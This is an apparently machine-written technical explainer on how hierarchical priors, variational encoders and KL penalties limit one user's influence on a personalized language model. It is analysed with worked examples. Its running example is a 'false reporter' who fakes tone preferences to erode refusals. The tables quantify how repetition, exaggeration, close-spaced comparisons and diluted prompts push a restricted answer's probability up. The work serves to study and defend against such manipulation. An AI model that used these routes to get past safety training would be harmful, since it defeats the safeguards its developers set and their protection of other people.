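# Limiting one user's influence on a personalized model by shrinkage toward population preferences

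## What does it mean to limit one user's influence on a personalized model?

A personalized language model adapts its responses to one person. It learns what that person likes from their reports, meaning any preference signal they give, such as a rating, a correction, or a choice between two responses. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit with a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A model that cannot tell people apart can either always give the majority's response, which disappoints the same 49% every time, or alternate, which disappoints everyone about half the time. A personalized model can give each person the response they prefer.

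The person who benefits from the reports also chooses them. A user can exaggerate a taste, repeat the same rating fifty times or invent a preference, and a system that takes reports at face value will adapt to them. This often harms nobody, but it matters more when the user wants restricted behavior, meaning responses that the base policy (the response-generating model before any adaptation to the user) was trained to refuse.

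Designers have several ways to keep one person's reports from changing a model too much. The basic idea is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate made from one person's data toward the value for the whole population. A hierarchical prior does this by building in the assumption that most people are near the average. A KL penalty discourages moving the probability distribution over responses away from the base policy's. Two cruder tools are an influence cap, which limits the total change that one user's reports can cause, and an update limit, which limits the change in a single training step or period.

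### From choices to a personal model

The usual raw material is the pairwise choice. A user sees two responses, A and B, to the same prompt and picks one. To turn such choices into scores, most systems rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a reward r and sets the probability of choosing A over B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A reward advantage of 1 raises a response's chance to 73%, an advantage of 2 to 88%, and an advantage of 3 to 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every response's reward doesn't change these probabilities. The formula also allows for people sometimes picking the response they like less, which they do more often when the rewards are close.

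Nobody observes rewards directly, so engineers fit a reward model, a learned function that scores responses. They adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Then they train the policy, the model that writes the responses, to produce text that the reward model scores highly. Reports therefore affect the policy's behavior in two steps, and a limit on one user's influence can be applied at either step.

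Conventional training pools everyone's choices into one reward model. Barreto and colleagues need only one extra piece of data to personalize it, a non-identifying label that shows which person made each choice. Their system first learns a set of reward features from many people. These features are numerical properties of a response that different people care about to different degrees, and one person's reward is a weighted sum of them. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and learns only that user's weights, which takes a few examples.

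This structure suggests a simple way to write down a user. Let θ_u stand for the weights of user u, and split them:

θ_u = μ + δ_u.

Here μ is the population value, taken from the population model fitted to many users, and δ_u is the personal deviation. A user who has reported nothing gets a deviation of zero. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) surveys reward model architectures that make a similar split between a user-specific part and a universal part.

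As a running example, suppose there is one feature, tone, which measures how blunt a response is, and θ_u is the weight that user u puts on bluntness. Across the population, this weight follows a normal distribution with mean μ = 0 and standard deviation 1. A person with the average weight of 0 picks the blunter of two responses half the time. A person with a weight of 2, choosing between responses one unit of bluntness apart, picks the blunter one 88% of the time. About 2.3% of people have a weight of 2 or more.

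The example also includes a restricted request that the base policy answers with probability 0.001. Over 100 independent attempts, a user has roughly a 10% chance of getting at least one answer. If adaptation raised the probability to 0.01, the model would still refuse 99 times in 100, but the user's chance of getting at least one answer would rise to 63%.

Gârbacea counts style, tone and verbosity as clearly appropriate to personalize, asks for safeguards on value-laden topics, and holds that factual accuracy and safety-critical information must stay the same for everyone. Tone and the restricted request fall on opposite sides of this division. But the system learns from reports, and a report about one kind of behavior can affect the other.

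### Influence as a worst case

Because the user picks the reports, the average effect of typical behavior is the wrong thing to measure. What counts is the most that any choice of reports could achieve. Write θ̂_u(D) for the value that the system fits to user u from a set of reports D. With no reports it falls back on μ. The user's influence on their own model is then

I_own = the largest value of |θ̂_u(D) − μ| over every set of reports D that the user could submit.

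If I_own equals C, any two sets of reports produce models at most 2C apart, since each result lies within C of μ. When the model has thousands of weights instead of one, the bars stand for a distance between vectors. The choice of distance matters because a small change in weights can cause a large change in behavior.

Fitting by maximum likelihood alone does not bound I_own. Suppose a user picks the blunter response ten times out of ten, each time from a pair one unit apart. The probability of that record is σ(θ)^10, which is 0.04 at θ = 1, 0.62 at θ = 3 and 0.94 at θ = 5. It approaches 1 as θ grows, so no finite value of θ is the best fit. The same is true after a single comparison. In practice, fitting stops after some number of steps, so the estimate is finite, but its value then depends on the training schedule, which may have been chosen without considering influence.

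A user can also affect the population model if the company trains it on that user's reports. This second influence, I_pop, is the largest change in μ that one user's reports can cause when everyone else's reports are held fixed. I_pop can be much smaller than I_own. If μ is the plain average of 10,000 personal values, a user who moves their own value by 2 moves μ by 0.0002. A designer might reasonably tolerate a large I_own, since a rude assistant mostly affects the user who asked for it, and still insist on a tiny I_pop, since everyone's model is shrunk toward μ. But averaging only divides a user's effect by the number of users, and doesn't cap it. If personal values are unbounded, a user who moves their own by 20,000 moves the average by 2.

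How a company collects its data also determines each person's share of it. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a reward model's error on its training data and its error on the population at large. Adding raters keeps shrinking this bound, while collecting more choices from the same raters shrinks it only up to a point. For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest with one choice per rater. They are concerned with accuracy, but this arrangement also reduces each person's influence. Each person supplies 0.01% of the data if 10,000 people make one choice each, compared with 1% if 100 people make 100 choices each.

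I_own and I_pop are distances in parameter space. What happens to the 0.001 in the running example depends on how the policy turns weights into responses, so neither distance determines it.

### Three users with the same data

We will test every limit on three example users. The honest outlier has unusual tastes, with a true weight of 2 on bluntness. The exaggerator has a moderate taste for blunt responses, with a true weight of 1, but chooses as if it were 2, perhaps out of irritation at a model that keeps drifting back to politeness. Whether a limit itself encourages this is a question of strategyproofness, since a rule is strategyproof if no user gains by misreporting. The false reporter has no particular view on tone, but wants an answer to the restricted request and expects that a model that has learned to drop its caveats will also drop some refusals.

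| User | True weight on bluntness | Blunter choices per 100, if truthful | Blunter choices per 100, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest outlier | 2 | 88 | 88 |
| Exaggerator | 1 | 73 | 88 |
| False reporter | 0 | 50 | 88 |

The last column gives expected numbers for pairs one unit apart. All three sets of choices follow the same probability distribution, and fitted values are computed from the choices. So no rule that uses only the choices can treat these people differently on average, no matter how many choices are recorded.

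Treating outliers as suspect does not solve this problem, because about 23,000 honest people in a population of a million have a weight of 2 or more. A real false reporter may well be cruder than the one in the table and mark down every refusal, but an honest user could produce the same record, such as a nurse who keeps getting refusals to ordinary questions about overdose thresholds. Other information might separate the two, such as the text of the conversations or the history of the account. Priors, KL penalties, caps and update limits do not use this information in their basic form, so a limit on how far the false reporter can move from the average applies equally to the honest outlier.

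### Evidence that people shape their reports

The exaggerator is also a practical concern. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested experimentally whether people change their behavior to shape an algorithm's later recommendations. They recruited 750 participants online and analyzed data from 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behavior. Each participant used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip songs. The player chose songs at random regardless of clicks, so the groups could differ only in what they believed about the algorithm.

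The researchers varied those beliefs in two ways. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing about it.

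Participants who were told that likes and dislikes mattered gave an average of 11.7, compared with 6.4 for those who were told that listening time mattered. The group given no information fell in between, about three from each. Promising participants personal recommendations also increased likes and dislikes by 3.6 and skips within the first five seconds of a song by 3.0.

People may have clicked "like" more often merely to please an experimenter who had just mentioned the button. Cen and colleagues have a fairly good answer to this. The listening-time group cut back on likes although its instructions never mentioned them, and participants who were promised recommendations changed their behavior even without a description of the algorithm. The researchers were surprised, however, that people who expected recommendations did not respond to the description of the algorithm significantly more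 than the others did, since they had more reason to act on it. They suggest that participants brought habits from other platforms.

These numbers mostly show people sending more reports, not false ones. In the survey that followed, about 47% of participants described deliberately shaping their recommendations on platforms they use. That figure is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT sort the free-text answers in ten separate sessions and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Individual answers give clearer evidence of false reports. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they love punk and wanted more of it. Another withheld the thumbs-up from songs they liked to keep similar ones from filling the feed. The punk fan misreported their opinion of the song to express a real taste, so a user can be both honest and exaggerating in a single click.

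This evidence comes from recommenders, not language models, and participants had only a few songs at stake. The study measured average effects, so it cannot show how many participants acted strategically, and none of them were trying to obtain anything restricted. It supports treating the exaggerator as realistic, but evidence for the false reporter has to come from elsewhere.

### How deployed assistants personalize in late 2026

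The big consumer assistants personalize largely through memory, which is stored text about the user that the system places in the model's context. In ChatGPT, a background process writes and revises this memory from many past conversations, and users can read and correct a summary of it, according to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*. *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude now shares one memory between its chat and Cowork, where users hand it tasks, and adds topics during a conversation. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, takes notes on users' preferences and feedback, according to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*.

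The alternative is to train the adaptation into weights. The startup Engram does this for teams, as its founders describe in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. It mostly uses adapters, which are small sets of added weights that leave the original model unchanged. Quartz (2026) put the company's funding at $98 million and named Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI firm Harvey as early partners, so its customers are organizations and the "user" may be a whole team. Gârbacea expects hybrids to work best, with context for immediate needs and training for stable, long-term preferences.

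A prior or a cap applies most directly when a system trains weights or a reward model for each user, because μ and δ_u can then exist as actual numbers. Stored memory contains no fitted deviation to shrink. It also leaves the shared weights unchanged, so it cannot affect the population model unless the company later trains on the conversations. A KL divergence still makes sense for stored memory, because the model's distribution of responses can be compared with and without the memory in context. A cap on parameters has only a looser counterpart, such as a limit on how much remembered text may enter the context or which topics it may cover.

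## How far does a hierarchical prior hold a user's model near the population?

A hierarchical prior adds to the split θ_u = μ + δ_u the assumption that personal deviations follow a known distribution across the population, usually a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². Large deviations are then rare, so the system needs a lot of evidence before it assigns one to a user. The prior is called hierarchical because the model has two levels, with users' weights varying around the population value and each user's reports varying around that user's own weight.

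### The shrinkage weight

The calculation is simplest when reports are numbers. Suppose a user rates how blunt they want responses to be, and each report x_i equals their true weight plus a random error with variance σ². (A bare σ² always means this noise variance. With an argument, σ(z) is still the logistic function.) After n reports with average x̄, the most probable weight is the value of θ that minimizes

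Σ(x_i − θ)² / (2σ²) + (θ − μ)² / (2τ²).

The left term grows as θ moves away from the reports, and the right term grows as θ moves away from the population value. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so n(θ − x̄)/σ² + (θ − μ)/τ² = 0. Solving for θ gives

θ̂_u = μ + w(x̄ − μ), where w = n / (n + k) and k = σ²/τ².

Here w is the shrinkage weight, the share of the estimate that comes from the user's own data. The estimate equals the plain average of the user's reports and k extra reports that each equal μ. The constant k is larger when reports are noisier or when people in the population differ less.

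An engineer can reach the same estimate without mentioning probability. Substituting θ = μ + δ and multiplying by 2σ² turns the expression into

Σ(x_i − μ − δ)² + kδ²,

which is ordinary least squares plus a squared penalty of strength k on the personal deviation. Any system that fits numerical reports with such a penalty therefore has the same shrinkage weight, whether or not its designers think of it as Bayesian.

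### What exaggeration and repetition achieve

In the running example, μ = 0 and τ² = 1, and a noise variance of 10 gives k = 10. If an honest outlier with a true weight of 2 sends five reports, w is 1/3 and the expected estimate is only 0.67. After ninety reports, w is 0.9 and the expected estimate is 1.8.

A user who wants the estimate to land on a target t can invert the formula. Their reports must average

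μ + (t − μ)/w = μ + (t − μ)(1 + k/n).

The user must report 6 each time to reach 2 with five reports. They don't need to know k, because they can keep raising their reports until the responses change enough.

| Reports n | Shrinkage weight w | Average report needed to reach 2 | Highest estimate if reports stop at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 22 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 4 | 1.5 |
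| 20 | 0.67 | 3 | 2 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The last column shows the estimates when the rating scale runs only from −3 to 3. Five reports can then move the estimate to at most 1, twenty to 2, and ninety to 2.7. In the notation of the previous section, I_own is 3w for a user who sends n reports on this scale, and it approaches 3 as reports accumulate. This limit exists only because the scale is bounded. On an unbounded scale, I_own is infinite even for a single report, since a large enough report can move the estimate any distance when w is above zero. Shrinkage therefore scales down a user's influence but doesn't cap it, and the user can offset the reduction by sending larger reports or more of them.

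Repetition works because the formula treats every report as independent evidence. A user who submits the same rating fifty times raises w from 0.09 to 0.83, although the last 49 ratings add no information. A more careful model can assume that the errors in any two reports from the same user have correlation ρ. The average of n reports then has error variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), and w cannot exceed 1/(1 + ρk) however many reports the user submits. With ρ = 0.1 and k = 10, that limit is one half. A cap on the number of reports that count would have a similar effect. Neither change stops exaggeration from working, because a user whose weight stays at one half can still move the estimate to 2 by reporting 4.

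### Choices between two responses

A choice, unlike a rating, has no size to exaggerate. This makes the prior a good deal more effective. Suppose a user picks the blunter response n times out of n, always from pairs one unit apart, with μ = 0 and τ² = 1. Maximum likelihood alone has no finite answer for such a record. With the prior, the most probable weight maximizes n·log σ(θ) − θ²/2, and setting the derivative to zero gives

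n·σ(−θ) = θ.

The left side is the combined push of the reports. It shrinks as θ grows, because at a high θ the model already predicts another blunt choice. The right side is the pull of the prior, which grows with θ. The two sides balance at a θ of about 1.63 for 10 choices, 3.36 for 100 and 5.25 for 1,000. The balance point therefore grows roughly logarithmically with the number of choices, rising by a little under two units for each tenfold increase.

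The estimate grows slowly, but it has no ceiling, and it takes few choices to reach the values that matter in practice. Seventeen identical choices are enough to reach 2. A thousand take the estimate to a value that only about one person in 13 million exceeds if the population really is normal with standard deviation 1. For the three example users, who each pick the blunter response 88 times in 100, the prior has little effect, lowering the estimate from 1.99 to 1.83.

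The prior does limit how far any single choice can move the estimate. If a pair differs by d on the feature, flipping the user's label on it adds exactly dθ, a linear term with slope d, to the quantity that the system minimizes, because log σ(dθ) − log σ(−dθ) = dθ. The prior gives that quantity a curvature of at least 1/τ² everywhere, so the flip moves the estimate by at most τ²d, which is 1 in the example. The actual movement is usually smaller. Flipping one label lowers the estimate from 1.63 to 1.24 in a unanimous record of ten choices, and from 3.36 to 3.14 in a unanimous record of a hundred.

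Because the bound shrinks with d, a designer might conclude that pairs of nearly identical responses are safe. For one choice that is correct. Over a long record it is wrong, because someone who always picks the very slightly blunter response must, under the Bradley-Terry model, care about bluntness enormously. With a spacing of d, the balance becomes θ/τ² = n·d·σ(−dθ). Multiplying both sides by θ and writing z for dθ gives θ²/τ² = n·z·σ(−z), and z·σ(−z) never exceeds 0.278. So when μ = 0, n choices can push the estimate to 0.53·τ·√n and no further, whatever the spacing. The user reaches that limit when the pairs are close together:

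| Identical choices | Estimate, pairs one unit apart | Estimate, most effective spacing | That spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.67 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 5.28 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 5.25 | 16.7 | 0.08 |

A hundred choices between close options move a user's model slightly further from the population than a thousand choices between options one unit apart. The system normally picks the pairs, but the user has some control over how close the options are, because they write the prompts and can skip comparisons.

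Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, show what can happen without such a penalty. They represent each user by a shared embedding (a list of learned numbers) plus a personal offset, the same split as μ and δ_u, but their training objective puts no explicit penalty on the size of the offset. In one test, they took ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. Under Bradley-Terry, a preference that never fails implies an infinite reward gap, so the ideal response for those three users has length zero. The trained model did produce empty responses for all three, though its training data contained none. Li and colleagues count this as a success because the model inferred the optimum that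 the simulated preferences imply. But consistent choices were enough to produce a model that would be useless to a real person who merely likes brevity.

### Several tastes at once

A real user has many weights, and the prior then has a mean vector and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each taste varies across people and which tastes go together. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, give the vector form of the shrinkage formula, which marketing researchers have long used to estimate consumers' tastes from a few purchases:

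estimate = (I − B) × (the user's own maximum likelihood estimate) + B × μ, with B = (I + ΣXᵀX/σ²)⁻¹.

The matrix X lists the attributes of the options in each of the user's observations. With one taste and n observations of unit size, B reduces to k/(n + k), which is 1 − w. Liu and Zhang also describe a 2007 result by Evgeniou and colleagues that this estimate equals a penalized regression toward the population mean, where the inverse of Σ sets the strength of the penalty.

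The formula is only approximate when users make choices instead of giving numerical ratings. Liu and Zhang describe the behavior as qualitatively the same, which is fair for ordinary records. The formula fails for the unanimous record above, where the user's own maximum likelihood estimate is infinite and a weighted average with μ has no meaning. A determined manipulator would produce such records, so a designer should compute influence from the choice model itself.

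The prior's covariance matrix makes a weight harder to steer the less people differ on it. If a weight has a population variance of 0.01 instead of 1, k rises from 10 to 1,000, and ninety reports give w = 0.08 instead of 0.9. A system whose users nearly all want the same thing on some matter therefore automatically protects that matter more, though enough reports would still overcome the prior. To direct the penalty more precisely, an engineer could first separate common from diverging reward components, as *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) does, and let reports move only the diverging ones.

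Correlations between preferences weaken the prior's hold, because a report about one preference also moves the estimates of others. Suppose that bluntness and a dislike of caveats each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3 across the population. A user who reports only on bluntness and moves that estimate to 1.8 also moves the estimate for caveats to 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses this effect deliberately. Its belief model learns from population data how preferences correlate and summarizes each new user in one hidden variable, so an answer about any criterion updates the predictions for all the others. Honest users therefore have to answer many fewer questions, but a user who makes false reports about tone can also use these correlations to change other behavior.

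### Where the mean and the variance come from

We have so far treated μ and τ² as known. In practice, the system estimates them from other users, and an error in τ² changes every user's shrinkage weight.

To see how the estimation works, suppose each of many users sends five reports with noise variance 10. We can estimate the noise variance from the scatter within each user's reports, and μ from the average of all users' averages. Users' averages differ because of real differences in taste, with variance τ², and leftover noise, with variance 10/5 = 2. If the variance of the averages is 3, then τ² must be about 1.

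A hierarchical Bayes choice model does the same thing for choices, where no such subtraction is available. It estimates μ, Σ and every user's weights jointly, usually with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values and averages over them. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, fitted such models to seven datasets of people's choices among things like cars, beers and trips. They set aside 100 people from each dataset, fitted the population mean and covariance to everyone else, and used the result as the prior for each held-out person. For choices between two credit-card offers, this prior predicted 74.1% correctly before the person had made any choices, compared with 51.0%, about chance, for a prior centered on zero. The fitted prior's lead narrowed as people made more choices, as expected when w rises.

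The variance between users, τ², is harder to estimate than the mean. In the five-report example with six users, the variance of users' averages has a standard error of about 1.9, so an estimate of τ² that should be 1 can easily come out near zero. An estimate of 0.1 would raise k to 100 and give a new user's five reports a weight of only 0.05. With 10,000 users, the standard error falls to about 0.04. Arcanjo and colleagues found something similar in data on Chinese car buyers, where priors fitted to fewer than about six people were far too confident.

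Their paper is mainly about replacing population data with a language model's guesses, and they ran into a related problem there. They asked the language model for a plausible range around each guess, but had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before people's choices could move the estimates at a reasonable speed. Since k depends on the square of the prior's width, a prior sixteen times too narrow multiplies k by 256. A k of 10 would become 2,560, and ninety reports would then carry a weight of only 0.03. A test that measures only resistance to manipulation would rate this mistake as excellent security.

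A population must also contain enough variety to learn from. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) studies systems that share reward features across users and fit separate weights for each user. Kang proves that these systems reach the best possible learning rates only if users' weights cover every direction that could change which response is best. A company that fits its prior to a narrow early user base will therefore underestimate how much later users can legitimately differ.

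### Variational models

Running a sampler for every user is slow, so language-model researchers often train a neural network to do the inference in one step. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential version of this method. A network called the encoder takes a few of the user's labeled pairs and outputs a normal distribution over a latent vector z, a short list of numbers that represents the user's hidden preferences. The reward model then scores each response given z. Training maximizes how well the scores predict the user's choices, minus a penalty for the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a fixed prior.

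Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this prior as a standard normal distribution and the strength of the penalty as β. For one coordinate of z with mean m and variance v, the penalty works out to

β · (m² + v − 1 − log v) / 2.

The part that depends on the mean is βm²/2, the same squared penalty as before, with β acting as 1/τ². Doubling the distance from the population center quadruples the charge. (Unlike the KL penalty to the base policy, this one concerns the distribution over a user's preferences, not over responses.)

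A variational model resembles hierarchical Bayes during training, but less so afterwards. A hierarchical Bayes model solves the penalized problem again for each new user, so the penalty applies to any deviation that the user's records cause. In a variational model, engineers train the encoder under a penalty averaged over the training users and then freeze it. A new user's pairs pass through the encoder once, with no penalty on the output. If a manipulator submits a record unlike any in the training data, the formula does not limit the size of m. The encoder's uncertainty estimate may not help either. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a version of the method that sets the variance to zero during evaluation and uses only the mean, so an uncertain estimate affects the rewards as much as a confident one.

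Poddar and colleagues tested one of these encoders by flipping some of the labels that simulated users gave at test time. With a quarter flipped, the personalized reward model still predicted preferences better than earlier methods, and more labeled pairs made it more accurate even under noise. With half flipped, it did no better than a single shared reward model, which is the right fallback because labels flipped at random half the time contain no information about the user.

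Random errors partly cancel, however, whereas a false reporter's errors all point the same way. Kim and Kim tested consistent errors on a simple synthetic dataset about pets by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every one of a user's pairs. In a model that had learned to tell users apart, the latent mean changed sign but kept roughly the same size, and the variance stayed the same. The encoder therefore placed a user who lied about every pair about as far from the population as an honest user, on the opposite side and with equal confidence. In other models the swap changed nothing because of posterior collapse, a training failure in which the reward model ignores z and so treats all users alike.

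### Mixture priors and weights that must sum to one

A population's preferences may cluster around several centers, but a single normal distribution has only one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the standard normal prior with a learned mixture of K normal distributions, one for each preference style found across users. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark of simulated users, the paper's reward model predicted 95.3% of choices correctly in the setting with the most diverse preferences. With a standard normal prior instead, accuracy fell to 91.7%. Removing the KL penalty altogether gave 93.3%, so a prior of the wrong shape was worse than none on this benchmark. On a set of Reddit summaries, the differences were under two and a half points, and the standard normal did slightly better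 than no penalty.

A mixture prior also changes the penalty a manipulator faces. A user whose distribution matches one of the K styles incurs a KL divergence of at most log K, however far that style lies from the others. With eight styles this bound is 2.1, whereas under a standard normal prior a mean of 5 alone contributes 12.5. The mixture therefore penalizes imitating a common type of user only lightly, but still heavily penalizes a type unlike any of the styles. How well this protects the model depends on whether any of the common types is itself a problem.

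Lee and colleagues combine a user's comparisons in a way that resembles the normal calculation. The encoder assigns each comparison a mean and variance, and the user's overall mean is an average that gives more weight to comparisons with smaller variances. The hierarchical formula includes μ in that average as k extra reports. Lee and colleagues' average omits μ, so any pull toward the population has to come from the encoder's training and from later steps. Repeating a comparison also increases its influence here, because fifty copies count as fifty independent observations. They pull the mean toward that comparison and divide its contribution to the variance by fifty.

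A later step in this design does limit how far a user can move the model. The system turns the user's distribution into K nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and the personal reward is the average of K shared reward functions under those weights. The personal reward therefore stays within the range that the shared functions span, however long the user's record is.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, build the same kind of boundary into the model's parameters. They train one expert model per reward, such as one measure of story quality, and give each user a weighted average of the experts. The weights start from a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over sets of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The experts are weighted equally before any feedback, and afterward the system uses the average of the weights that remain plausible. With 100 comparisons or fewer, these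 weights varied less across samples of a user's choices than maximum likelihood weights did. The system also rescales the reward differences within each pair of responses so that the largest is 1, which prevents a user from gaining extra influence by choosing between nearly identical responses.

Unlike the other priors in this section, this one does not use data from other users. It is centered on an equal mixture of the experts, which may not match what most people want, but no user can move that center. With sixteen experts, as in the story-writing task, each starts at about 6%, and a long enough record of consistent choices can bring one of them close to 100%. The Dirichlet prior slows this shift, and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 caps it. The constraints on the weights also limit honest users. Someone who dislikes a quality that one of the experts was trained to produce can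 reduce that expert's weight toward zero but cannot make it negative.

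## What does a KL penalty to the base policy limit?

A hierarchical prior limits the weights that a system fits to a user. But the user sees the policy's output, and training that optimizes the reward hard enough can turn modest weights into large changes in behavior. A KL penalty limits these changes by subtracting β from the reward for each unit of KL divergence from the base policy. Most implementations still use this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Work on personalization relies on it too. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) lists reference policies, as base policies are called in this role, among the mechanisms that help prevent uncontrolled drift.

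### The best policy under the penalty

Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the base policy answers prompt x with response y, and π(y|x) for the same probability after adaptation. Training maximizes

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)].

E_π is an average over responses drawn from the adapted policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and large when the adapted policy often gives responses that the base policy almost never gives. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

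Lambert derives the optimum in a few lines. Putting both terms under one average turns the objective into

−β · E_π[log( π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) )].

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all responses, so we divide it by its sum, Z(x). The objective then equals −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x), where

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*. Each probability under π* is the base probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

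This formula depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect. For any two responses, the ratio of their probabilities is the base policy's ratio times exp(reward difference/β). *GARDO* (2025) uses this form to analyze image generators. If two responses are equally likely under the base policy, any difference in their final probabilities comes from the learned reward.

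A bound follows when the rewards are bounded. Suppose that all rewards for a prompt lie within a range of length R. Z(x) is the base policy's average of exp(r/β), so it lies between the smallest and largest values of exp(r/β). Dividing by it gives

exp(−R/β) ≤ π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ≤ exp(R/β).

This holds for every response to every prompt. The same argument works if the reward is the sum of a population part and a personal part. The optimal policy for the population part then replaces π₀, and R is the range of the personal part alone, so the bound limits how far one user's policy can move from the population policy. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) proves a related bound on the average probability ratio between the optimal policies of two reward models, in terms of exp(|reward difference|/β).

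### What an inflated reward achieves

Suppose that the restricted answer scores g higher than every other response to its prompt. If the base policy gives it with probability p, the optimal policy gives it with probability

p · exp(g/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(g/β)).

With p = 0.001 and a gap of 1, this is about 0.7% at β = 0.5 and about 96% at β = 0.1. A gap of 5 at β = 0.5 also gives 96%, because 5/0.5 and 1/0.1 are both 10. A user who can inflate this gap in learned reward fivefold therefore cancels a fivefold increase in the penalty. Even at 0.7%, someone who tries 100 times has a 52% chance of getting at least one such answer, compared with 10% under the base policy.

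How far a user can inflate the reward depends on how the system fits it. Suppose that the learned bluntness feature rates the restricted answer one unit blunter than a refusal, which is plausible when refusals are full of caveats. The gap then equals the user's fitted weight on bluntness, and the weights that the hierarchical prior allowed in the running example lead to these probabilities of a restricted answer:

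| Blunter choices in the user's record | Fitted weight | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 of 10 | 1.63 | 0.5% | 2.5% | over 99.9% |
| 88 of 100 | 1.83 | 0.6% | 3.7% | over 99.9% |
| 100 of 100 | 3.36 | 2.8% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 5.25 | 16% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The third row applies to the honest outlier, the exaggerator and the false reporter. At β = 0.5, the restricted answer becomes 37 times as likely for each of them, although none of their reports was about a restricted request. The penalty is the same for a change in refusals as for any other change of the same size, so a large enough reward outweighs it.

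Setting β = 1 still lets the model adapt to the user. If the base policy gives two responses equally often and one is a unit blunter than the other, a user with a fitted weight of 2 receives the blunter one 88% of the time, which is also how often that user would pick it. A designer who wants the model to give the preferred response more often than the user would pick it has to lower β, which also makes the restricted answer more likely.

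The table needs the prior to keep its weights finite, because a KL penalty alone doesn't. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on choices without a separate reward model, treats β · log(π/π₀) as the reward. If the record is unanimous, the fitted reward gap is infinite without a prior, so the best policy under DPO gives the rejected response zero probability at any finite β. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) explains that β can slow the policy's approach to this extreme but can't change where training ends, so only the training schedule limits the user's influence.

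### Averages can hide a large change

Raising the restricted answer's probability from p to q, and leaving the relative probabilities of all other responses alone, costs

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.001 and q = 0.5, this is 2.76 nats, a large divergence for one prompt. But engineers usually average the divergence over prompts. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines this average. If restricted requests make up 1% of traffic and nothing else changes, the average is 0.028 nats.

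At the exact optimum, this averaging does not weaken the penalty. The reward on restricted requests also gets only 1% of the weight, so reward and penalty shrink by the same factor and the formula for π* still holds for each prompt. The average becomes misleading when a company caps it or uses it to judge whether a model has changed too much. The user, who writes the prompts, can also lower the average by mixing any number of harmless requests with a few restricted ones.

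KL divergence also averages over responses, so occasional misbehavior adds little to it even on the prompt where it occurs. Raising the probability of the restricted answer from 0.001 to 0.01 gives a user who makes 100 attempts a better than even chance of success, but adds only 0.014 nats on that prompt and 0.00014 nats on average across traffic.

Real systems also estimate the divergence from samples. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that drawing more responses per prompt cannot make up for having too few prompts. For example, if 1% of prompts are restricted requests, about half of all batches of 64 prompts contain none. The paper also analyzes clipping the log probability ratio of each sampled response, a common way to stabilize training by keeping rare extreme values from dominating. Lower clipping thresholds reduce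 noise, but they also change the objective, and more data doesn't correct that change.

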